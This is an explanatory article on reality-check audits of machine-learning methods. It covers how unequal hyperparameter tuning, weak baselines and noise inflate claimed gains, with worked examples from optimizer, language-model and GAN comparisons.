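# Reality-check studies of crowded machine-learning method families

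## What is a reality-check study?

A reality-check study, or audit, re-evaluates many published methods for one machine-learning problem under the same conditions and with comparable tuning. Researchers carry out such studies when a problem has many competing methods and the original papers do not settle which works best. Optimizers, the rules for changing a neural network's weights during training, are a typical case. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) lists more than a hundred of them for deep learning. Most had been tested only in the paper that introduced them, so anyone choosing an optimizer had to rely largely on the inventors' own comparisons.

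The name comes from *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave et al., 2020), which re-ran loss functions for metric learning, the task of training a network to place similar images close together. Statisticians call much the same thing a "neutral comparison study".

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose that two image classifiers differ only in their loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a network's output is and that training pushes down. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained classifiers of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with the same standard network (ResNet-50) each time. One classifier had the usual loss, softmax cross-entropy: the network assigns a probability to every category, and the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of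 the correct one. Another had label smoothing, which replaces the usual target (1 for the correct category, 0 for the rest) with a mixture:

$$t'_k = (1-\alpha)\,t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

$t_k$ is the old target for category $k$, $K$ is the number of categories and $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the correct category falls to 0.9001 and the target for each wrong one rises to 0.0001, so total certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. Over eight training runs, the first classifier averaged 77.0% accuracy on the test images and the second averaged 77.6%.

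A method family is a set of methods for the same problem that differ in one component. Each method in the family is a variant. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, compared nine variants that differ in the loss. The baseline is the older or simpler method against which researchers measure a gain. In this example the baseline is softmax cross-entropy, and label smoothing improves on it by 0.6 percentage points.

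The smoothing strength $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training starts. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, is another. Kornblith and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ between 0.08 and 0.12, after exploratory runs had narrowed the range. That range is the search space, and the number of values tried, five, is the tuning budget.

Choosing fairly among settings requires data not used in training, so the images are split into three groups. The training data determine the network's weights. Kornblith and colleagues held back 50,046 of the training images as validation data, which they used to choose $\alpha$ and when to stop training. They used the test data only for the final score. (Confusingly, the images they used as test data are named the "validation set" in ImageNet.) Choosing settings or stopping points by looking at the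 test data is called test-set feedback, and it makes the final score too high.

The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's starting weights. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different scores, so each classifier needed eight runs.

The gain of 0.6 points was statistically significant across those runs, but uneven tuning may explain part of it. Kornblith and colleagues tried five values of label smoothing's extra setting. Plain cross-entropy has no such setting, and perhaps trying five values of something else, such as the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), would have improved the baseline too. This doubt applies less to sigmoid cross-entropy, a loss that treats every category as a separate yes-or-no question, because it has no extra setting either and still reached 77.9%. When Kornblith and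 colleagues switched to a different network, Inception v3, and kept the hyperparameters from the first one, the gain was 0.2 points from label smoothing and 0.5 from sigmoid cross-entropy. An audit examines doubts like these for a whole family of methods at once.

### How researchers build an audit

Researchers first choose which methods to test, because running them all is impractical. Schmidt and colleagues chose fifteen optimizers from their list by popularity. The ones they left out made up less than 4% of the mentions of optimizers in the 2020 paper titles and abstracts they searched. Choosing by popularity is defensible because it covers the methods people use, but it leaves out good methods that few have noticed.

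Next the auditors hold constant everything the methods share, such as the network architecture, the data and the preprocessing. Otherwise a gain from a larger network can be mistaken for a gain from a new loss. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) did this for seven generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Six had the same architecture. The seventh, BEGAN, needs a different kind of discriminator, so Lucic and colleagues gave it similar layers and roughly the same number of parameters. Such compromises are hard to avoid because published methods sometimes differ in more than one component.

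Each method then gets the same tuning budget. In their main search, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random hyperparameter settings per method. Schmidt and colleagues compared four budgets: a single run with default settings, and 25, 50 or 75 tuning runs. Equal budgets can still favor some methods. A method with many hyperparameters has a larger space to search in the same number of tries, which Lucic and colleagues accept as fair because practitioners face the same problem. Choosing the search ranges is more troublesome, since a range of learning rates that suits one optimizer may be useless for another. Schmidt and colleagues followed the inventors' guidance on ranges where they found any and otherwise used similar ranges for similar hyperparameters. They concede that these choices significantly affect the ranking.

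After finding the best setting for each method, the auditors train again with new seeds, 50 per method for Lucic and colleagues and ten for Schmidt and colleagues. A setting that did well once by luck will usually score lower in these runs. The auditors then summarize the distribution of scores, either as a mean with its spread or as the score a researcher can expect from a given tuning budget. Lucic and colleagues call it meaningless to compare GANs by their single best scores. More runs give more chances of a good score, so a weaker method with a large budget can beat a better one with a small budget.

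The last requirement is that the people doing the work be reasonably neutral. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, make this one of three conditions for a neutral comparison. The other two are that the comparison be the article's main purpose and that the methods, data sets and measures of success be chosen on rational grounds. They argue that even an honest inventor can bias a comparison, because an inventor tends to accept a rival method's poor result but look for a programming error when the new method does poorly. They also examined 55 journal articles on classification methods from 2010 to 2012. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than existing ones. Selection alone could explain much of that record, since few people write up a method that did worse, but readers have reason to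 discount the claims either way.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much inventors' comparisons favour their own methods. It covers a neighbouring field, the cleaning of data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. The study looked for pairs of methods that the newer method's inventors had compared and that authors with no stake in the pair had compared again later. The newer method did better in 18 of the 19 comparisons by inventors (94.7%), but in only 64.3% of the 77 later comparisons. A figure near 50% would have meant no progress, so the newer methods were better on average, but by less than their inventors' papers suggested. These numbers are a rough guide, because Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically and counted wins without regard to their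 size.

Full neutrality is rare in practice. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) adds that a team comparing methods should, as a whole, be about equally experienced with all of them. One of the few examples it gives is a comparison of two curve-fitting techniques by a team that included experts in both.

### Leaderboards, surveys and replications

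A leaderboard also ranks many methods on one test set, but each entry typically comes from the method's own authors, who did their own tuning. Lin (2018) describes an informal version in which each new paper repeats the earlier results and adds its own. Lin prefers this to the custom in information retrieval, the study of search systems, where authors could choose which methods to compare theirs against. Repeating earlier results keeps strong old ones in view, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning.

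Surveys collect published scores without re-running any experiments. An influential forerunner of the machine-learning audits was largely a survey. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) gathered the scores that papers at two major conferences reported from 1998 to 2008 on the test collections of TREC, an evaluation exercise for search systems. Dozens of experiments claimed improvements, many statistically significant, yet the scores showed little sign of rising over the decade. This was possible because many baselines scored below the median system from the original TREC exercise, so a method could clearly beat its baseline and still trail systems that were years old. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), reports that on one of the collections, Terrier, a publicly available search system, outscored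 all but four of the results published since its 2005 release.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, later found a problem with how people read these plots, which show results for short queries alongside record scores that systems had usually achieved with longer, more detailed ones. When the comparison was limited to short queries, weak baselines were still common, but some published systems had beaten the old records, and on two of the collections most had. The finding about baselines has therefore held up better than the claim that search did not improve.

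A replication tests whether a single paper's method gives the reported score again. A method can pass that test and still lose its claimed advantage in an audit. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) illustrates this. The study compared three kinds of recurrent network, which process text one step at a time: the long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, and two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and a cell found by an automated search. It gave all three the same total number of parameters and used an automatic optimizer for the tuning. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better.

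On the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, earlier papers had reported 65.4 for the highway network and 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size. With equal budgets of 24 million parameters, the highway network improved to 62.2, but the LSTM overtook it at 58.3, and the cell from the automated search reached 59.7. Scores varied by about 0.4 when models were retrained with new seeds, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. They think the highway network had less left to gain because its original experiments had probably involved more extensive tuning, which is nearly unavoidable when developing a method.

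Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, and they tested the highway network at only one depth. On a third text collection, Enwik8, the two designs tied, and both fell slightly short of the highway network's best published score. The team attributed the shortfall to training for about a tenth as long.

They also suggest why such problems become serious as a field matures. When neural language models first displaced their predecessors, the gains were large enough to show up even in careless comparisons. The gains of one similar neural network over another are much smaller, so differences in tuning can decide the ranking. What did the larger audits of GANs, deep metric learning and optimizers find? And is the same standard met in comparisons of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large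 learned dictionary?

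## How can a method look better without being better?

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each time a researcher picks hyperparameters and trains a model with either method, the score follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1. A team tries its new method 50 times and the baseline 5 times, then reports the best score of each. On average, the best of 5 tries is 71.16 and the best of 50 is 72.25, so the new method appears about 1.1 points better. It also wins about 91% of such comparisons, because each of the 55 tries is equally likely to give the highest score and 50 of them use the new method.

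Extra tries bring diminishing returns, and going from 50 to 500 would add only about 0.8 points. A team therefore needs the fewest extra tries to produce a false gain when the baseline has had only a handful.

Whether the gain survives a re-run depends on why the scores vary. If all the settings are equally good and only the random seed makes the scores differ, new runs of the winning setting will average 70 and the gain will disappear. If the settings really differ and the seed hardly matters, the winner will score about 72.25 every time. The gain is then reproducible, but it comes from extra tuning, since 45 more tries would on average bring the baseline to the same score. Most real cases are a mixture. If settings and seeds contribute equally to the variance, about half a point of the 1.1-point gain remains. Re-running with new seeds removes the part of the gain due to luck but not the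 part due to extra tuning, so auditors also need comparable tuning budgets.

### The expected best score

In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores beforehand, but a finished hyperparameter search provides a sample of it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed using that sample to estimate the best score that a smaller budget would have given. Sort the scores of the $N$ recorded runs from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$, and imagine drawing $k$ of them at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that all $k$ draws are no higher than $v_{(i)}$ is $(i/N)^k$. Subtracting the same chance for the next lower score gives the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best of the draws, so the expected best score is

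$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)} \left[ \left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k \right]$$

The formula assumes random search, in which each try is independent of the others. Using the formula takes no extra training, because the researchers already have the scores.

Suppose method A scored 70, 71, 71 and 72 in four recorded runs, and method B scored 64, 68, 72 and 76. With one try, the expected score is the mean, which is 71 for A and 70 for B. With two tries, the expected best score weights the four scores, from lowest to highest, by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. That gives (64 + 3×68 + 5×72 + 7×76)/16 = 72.5 for B and 71.4 for A. A is therefore the better choice for a single run, but B is better when there are two.

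The estimate is too low on average, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. Drawing with repeats means that the same run can come up twice, which wastes a try. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every possible set of $k$ different runs, which replaces the bracket in the formula with $\binom{i-1}{k-1}/\binom{N}{k}$. For the two methods above, the results are:

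| Tries | A, original formula | B, original formula | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

The error is larger for B because its scores vary more. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations of document classifiers, with 25 recorded runs, this difference in error reversed a ranking. For budgets of 20 to 25 tries, the original formula put a simple network ahead of an LSTM that was actually better. They also tested the usual confidence intervals for the expected best score, which are computed by resampling the recorded runs many times. With 50 recorded runs, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20 tries. The curve is most reliable at budgets well below the number of recorded runs.

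Rankings also change with the number of settings tried in real comparisons. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two classifiers that grade the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, but a convolutional neural network did better with more. A team that tried 8 settings and a team that tried 40 would have published opposite conclusions, each correct for the number of settings tried.

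Readers can account for unequal tuning only if they know each method's tuning budget, and few papers reported it. Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 50 papers with experiments from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% the ranges searched. Even incomplete information can settle some comparisons. If a method wins with the smaller budget, tuning it more will not change the conclusion. If it wins with the larger budget, either the method or the extra tuning may be responsible.

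### The search space

The number of hyperparameter values tried means little without the range they were drawn from. Suppose a method works well only when its learning rate lies within one factor of ten. Researchers who draw ten values at random, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, from a range spanning six factors of ten have an 84% chance of hitting the good region at least once. If the range spans two factors of ten and includes the region, the chance is 99.9%, and if the range misses the region, it is zero. In *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that random search's performance depends critically on the boundaries of the search space, and that good boundaries are hard to pick without prior knowledge of the problem.

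Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, suggest that the hyperparameter search space may be the single most important explanation for published optimizer rankings. Their argument is based on inclusion, where one optimizer includes another if some choice of its hyperparameters reproduces the other, exactly or as closely as one likes. With exhaustive tuning, the more general optimizer cannot do worse, because the search also covers the settings that reproduce the simpler one.

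Three common optimizers form such a chain. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights $\theta_t$ change. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step the opposite way, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one:

$$u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}$$

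With $\gamma = 0$ the sum contains only the latest gradient, so momentum includes SGD. Adam, probably the best-known optimizer in deep learning, keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, separately for each weight:

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \beta_2 s_t + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}} + \epsilon}$$

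(This leaves out a correction for the early steps, which a suitable learning-rate schedule can absorb.) Dividing by $\sqrt{s_{t+1}}$ gives every weight its own step size. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, is there to prevent division by zero, and most researchers never touch it. But suppose that someone sets $\beta_1 = \gamma$ and $\alpha = \epsilon\eta/(1-\gamma)$. The update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{s_{t+1}}/\epsilon + 1}$$

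As $\epsilon$ grows, $\sqrt{s_{t+1}}/\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the separate step sizes disappear. Adam's average $m_{t+1}$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times momentum's sum $u_{t+1}$, so the update approaches $\theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}$, which is momentum. Adam therefore includes momentum only if the search space allows large values of $\epsilon$, so Choi and colleagues count Adam with a fixed $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ as different optimizers.

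One objection is that the required settings might be too hard to find on any realistic budget. Earlier experiments seemed to support this, but they tuned few settings. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017), Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and its decay schedule, and reported that Adam was less accurate than SGD on every task they tried. Schneider, Balles and Hennig tuned only the learning rate for the results published with *DeepOBS* (2019), their benchmark suite for optimizers. They found that no optimizer was best throughout and that Adam sometimes lost to simpler ones.

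Using Wilson and colleagues' code for an image classifier, Choi and colleagues reproduced the original ranking when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. They found a similar dependence on tuning in two other tasks. When they tuned only the learning rate, momentum beat Adam on a second image task, from the *DeepOBS* suite, and plain SGD did slightly better than both on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. When they tuned every hyperparameter, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD third on both tasks. In their own experiments on four further tasks, with 50 or 100 tries per optimizer, no optimizer did worse than any of its special cases by more than the margin of error, which is consistent with the inclusions.

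However, the tie on the image classifier is little evidence for Adam's central idea of giving each parameter its own step size. The final search range for $\epsilon$ there ran from a million to ten billion, and at such values Adam loses its separate step sizes and is practically momentum. On a large language-modelling task, the range that worked was far lower, $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the choice of optimizer mattered much more. Adam reached the target error there in 60% of the steps that momentum needed. Because Adam includes momentum as a special case, it can't do worse with good enough tuning, but that doesn't predict whether it will do better, or by how much.

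Even closely related optimizers can need different search ranges. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates larger values of $\gamma$ than ordinary momentum. Choi and colleagues therefore started with wide ranges, narrowed them for each optimizer and task, and checked that the best values lay away from the edges. They concede that the effort behind such choices is hard to measure, because their first guesses drew on experience with particular models and optimizers.

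### Rankings that depend on the budget

A method with more hyperparameters may have a higher best score and still be a worse choice for someone with little time to tune it. Suppose each hyperparameter has a good region covering a sixth of its range. With one hyperparameter, 50 random tries are almost certain to land in that region at least once. With three, a try must land in all three good regions at once, which happens one time in 216, so 50 tries have only about a 21% chance of finding a good setting.

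*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) includes tuning effort in the comparison. It defines an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution over its hyperparameters, which the optimizer's inventors should ideally supply. The inventors of Adam and SGD hadn't supplied one, so the team ran a broad random search on a set of benchmark tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to them. They then used the same distribution for every task and calculated the expected best score at each tuning budget with the formula from Dodge and colleagues.

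Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget tested, up to 100 tries. Variants of SGD scored about 20% lower at small budgets and about 10% lower at large ones. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned started lower but came within 2–3% of the simpler version as the budget grew. On the classification tasks, tuning only a few hyperparameters gave better average results up to a budget of 16 tries. Beyond that, versions with more tunable hyperparameters did better on some of the tasks.

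This is compatible with the inclusion argument, even though fully tuned Adam contains the version with only the learning rate tuned. Inclusion concerns the best score that any amount of tuning can reach, whereas Prabhu Teja S and colleagues measured how quickly a search gets there. They object that Choi and colleagues adjusted the search space for each task, which requires knowledge that someone facing a new problem lacks. The objection is a good one, but their own protocol is less neutral than they claim when they call it "entirely free of arbitrary human choices". They chose the 20% cutoff and the shapes of the distributions, and the tasks they used to calibrate the distributions were largely the ones on which they later compared the optimizers. Their distribution for $\epsilon$ also stops at 1, so their search could not come close to the huge values that Choi and colleagues needed for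 Adam on some image tasks. On present evidence, someone with a new problem and a few dozen runs should probably tune Adam's learning rate and little else, but a claim that one update rule is inherently better needs a much wider search.

### Test data, baselines and bundled changes

Test-set feedback creates another best-of-many effect. A test set is itself a random sample, so a model's score on it differs from its accuracy on new data. If a classifier is right 70% of the time and the test set has 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of its score is

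$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or about 1.4 percentage points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared this simple calculation with the variation they measured on three classification tasks and found a close match.

Now suppose a team evaluates 50 settings of equal merit on those 1,000 examples and keeps the highest score. If the errors of the 50 models were independent, the winner's score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult examples, so the bias is smaller, but it is hard to detect. Rerunning with new seeds may not remove it, because the chosen setting suits these particular test examples. Fresh data would reveal the bias, and the team could have avoided it by using a separate validation set for all its choices from the start.

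A baseline's score can also be too low before anyone tunes the new method, because authors often copy it from an older paper that used a smaller tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues examined one such comparison, from the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. That paper compared a new model with three others and concluded that the new one was best. Dodge and colleagues re-tuned all four by random search and asked how many tries each needed before its expected best score matched its published one. The simplest baseline needed 2 and the new model needed 20. Larger budgets raised every model well above its published score, and the ranking of the models changed with the budget.

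The original authors did not report how they tuned, so these figures show only what random search would need, and they depend on search ranges that Dodge and colleagues had to choose. Still, the pattern is consistent with unequal tuning. Once a low baseline score is published, later papers can copy it, as happened with the contrastive and triplet losses in deep metric learning. Every new variant compared with that score then looks like a bigger improvement than it is.

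Even against a fair baseline, a new method can look better because of other changes introduced with it. Suppose a paper introduces a new loss together with better image preprocessing, and the score rises from 70 to 73. If the old loss with the new preprocessing scores 72.8, the new loss accounts for only 0.2 points. Changing one component at a time would show this, but many comparisons omit the run that combines the old method with the other changes. Learning-rate schedules are easy to overlook. On the image classifier from Wilson and colleagues' study, Choi and colleagues found that tuning the schedule in their own set-up was enough to give all the optimizers the same test error, even with the other optimizer hyperparameters at their old values. A new optimizer introduced with a better schedule would have looked like an improvement there.

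### Noise and selective publication

Even with equal tuning and a clean baseline, one run per method is weak evidence. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each source, on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and two language tasks. Redrawing the training and test examples from the available data caused the most variance. The network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. The team also repeated whole hyperparameter searches of up to 200 tries, and the results varied on average about as much as they did with new starting weights. Luck in tuning can therefore make results differ even between teams with identical budgets.

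Averaging over several seeds is the usual remedy, but it covers only part of this variance. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, even 100 runs gave an estimate no more precise than about two complete repetitions in which everything varied, including the tuning. Changing everything except the tuning gave much more precise estimates on most tasks, and 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated each time. The eight runs per classifier in the earlier label-smoothing example also miss some of the variance, since they share one set of tuned hyperparameters and one fixed collection of images.

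The published improvements on these tasks averaged about two standard deviations of a single run, which is not much larger than the noise. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a researcher who runs each method once and declares a winner if the gap is at least that large. When the methods were equally good, the researcher still declared the new one better about 10% of the time. When the new method was truly better, by enough to win at least three out of four paired runs, the researcher missed the improvement about 75% of the time. Researchers who rely on single runs will therefore discard many good ideas and accept some bad ones.

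Averaging 50 runs while keeping the same threshold cut false alarms to under 5%, but it missed about 90% of the real improvements because many were smaller than the threshold. The team's own rule counts how often the new method wins across paired runs. It requires a win rate significantly above 50% and data compatible with a rate of at least 75%. This rule gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of the real improvements. The exact rates depend on the simulation and on what the researchers count as a meaningful improvement, but single runs performed too badly for that choice to explain their failure.

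Selective publication raises the share of false alarms among published results. Suppose that 20 teams each test a different variant that does nothing, with one run per method. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, an average of two teams will see a gain large enough to publish, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If the other teams publish nothing, readers see only successes, even though nobody has cheated. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, advises them to report both what worked and what didn't. This would help readers judge how many attempts lie behind a success, though it may make a paper harder to publish.

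### What counts as fair tuning?

Auditors who want to remove these effects have to decide what equal treatment means, and each definition favours different methods.

The simplest way to tune methods equally is to try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each. This favours methods with few hyperparameters or a wide range of good settings. It also favours methods that are slow to train, because each try counts the same however long it takes. In the sentiment comparison by Dodge and colleagues, one training run took 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the convolutional network and 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Equal tries therefore gave the network about 24 times as much computing time, on stronger hardware. Older methods also benefit from years of use that have shown people where to search, which a count of tries doesn't capture.

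Equal compute accounts for how much computation each run takes, so it favours methods that train quickly. Schneider, Balles and Hennig recommend it in *DeepOBS*, particularly when methods differ in their number of hyperparameters. The winner can depend on how much compute is allowed. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words for a text classifier. With less than two hours of computing, simple fixed word vectors (GloVe) were best. With between about six hours and a day, it was better to add the output of a pretrained language model, ELMo, without training it further. With ten days, training ELMo further on the task gave the best results. Measuring compute matters less when comparing optimizers, because one step takes about the same amount of computation with each of them. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues got almost the same results when they measured the budget in training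 steps. Equal compute also favours efficient code, so a new method can lose merely because nobody has optimized its implementation yet.

Auditors can also skip the tuning and run each method with its authors' defaults. This is informative for users who will never tune anything, and it favours methods that work on many problems without adjustment. It also favours methods whose authors chose the defaults on tasks similar to those in the audit. A single poor default can make a method do badly. Across the four main tasks that Choi and colleagues studied, for example, the best values of $\epsilon$ spanned ten orders of magnitude, so no single default could have suited them all.

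Tuning to saturation means searching until further tries no longer improve the score. It comes closest to measuring which method is better in itself, and it removes the advantage of a larger budget. By the inclusion argument, it favours general methods with many hyperparameters, because the extra hyperparameters can only help once the effort of tuning them no longer counts. It also takes a lot of compute, and the score may stop improving only because the search space is too narrow. Choi and colleagues later noticed that fewer than 20 tries would have given similar results in many of their experiments, but they had already narrowed the search ranges for each task.

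How much tuning to allow each method depends on what the audit is for. Someone picking a method for a project needs to know how well it scores with the compute they have, so a comparison at equal compute or equal tries works best. Testing whether a new loss or update rule is a real advance calls for tuning closer to saturation, with the baseline tuned just as hard. Auditors can serve both purposes by plotting expected score against tuning budget, as Lucic and colleagues did for GANs, provided they also publish the search spaces they used.

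## Do the variants of generative adversarial networks differ?

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $\hat{x} = G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ scores both real images $x$ and generated ones for how real they look. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones and changing the generator so that its images score higher. Ideally, the generated images become so close to the real ones that the discriminator does no better than chance. But training may diverge, or the generator may produce little besides a few images that score high, a failure called mode collapse. Many GAN variants change the loss to prevent these failures.

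### How the losses differ

In the original GAN of 2014, the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is real. It minimizes

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over images. In the "minimax" version the generator minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(\hat{x}))]$, which directly opposes the discriminator. Unfortunately, this gives the generator almost no signal when its images are bad. If $a$ is the discriminator's raw output before the conversion to a probability, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, and $D$ is near zero for an obvious fake. The non-saturating version avoids this by having the generator minimize

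$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}[\log D(\hat{x})].$$

Its slope is $-(1-D)$, which is close to $-1$ for an obvious fake.

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) lets the discriminator output any number and drops the logarithms:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}[D(\hat{x})], \qquad L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}[D(\hat{x})]$$

In theory the generator then minimizes the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move the probability mass of the generated images onto that of the real ones. This holds only if the discriminator is the best one whose output never changes faster than its input. WGAN's inventors enforced such a limit by clipping every weight to a small range. A later variant, WGAN-GP, replaces the clipping with a gradient penalty in the discriminator's loss:

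$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert \nabla D(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The penalty pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 at random points between a real image and a generated one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

### Scoring the images

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers feed real and generated images to Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the activations of one of its layers. They then treat each set of activations as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and compute the distance between the two:

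$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, so FID rises when the generated images are wrong on average or vary too little. Lower is better, but even real images do not score zero: Lucic and colleagues compared real training images with real test images and got 1.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 5.19 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. FID also cannot detect copying, so a generator that reproduced its training images would get an excellent score.

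### The 2017 audit

Lucic and colleagues tested the four losses above and three others. LSGAN uses squared errors, DRAGAN adds a gradient penalty near the real images, and BEGAN's discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. For comparison, they included a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images without a discriminator. They used the datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

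The main search tried 100 random settings per model. These varied the learning rate (from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$), one of the Adam optimizer's averaging constants, whether the discriminator used batch normalization, the number of discriminator updates per generator update (one or five), and each model's own hyperparameters. A second search tried 50 settings per model from narrower ranges that had worked on Fashion-MNIST, much as a practitioner might reuse settings from an earlier project. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor.

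The 50 new runs with each model's best setting from the main search gave these mean FIDs and standard deviations:

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
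| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that they had no evidence that any model consistently beats the non-saturating GAN. Scores still differed on individual datasets, sometimes by a factor of two or more, although people often remember the study as finding that all GANs are equal. The best variant depended on the dataset. On CelebA, WGAN-GP scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0 (lower is better). On MNIST, WGAN-GP scored 20.3 and the non-saturating GAN 6.8.

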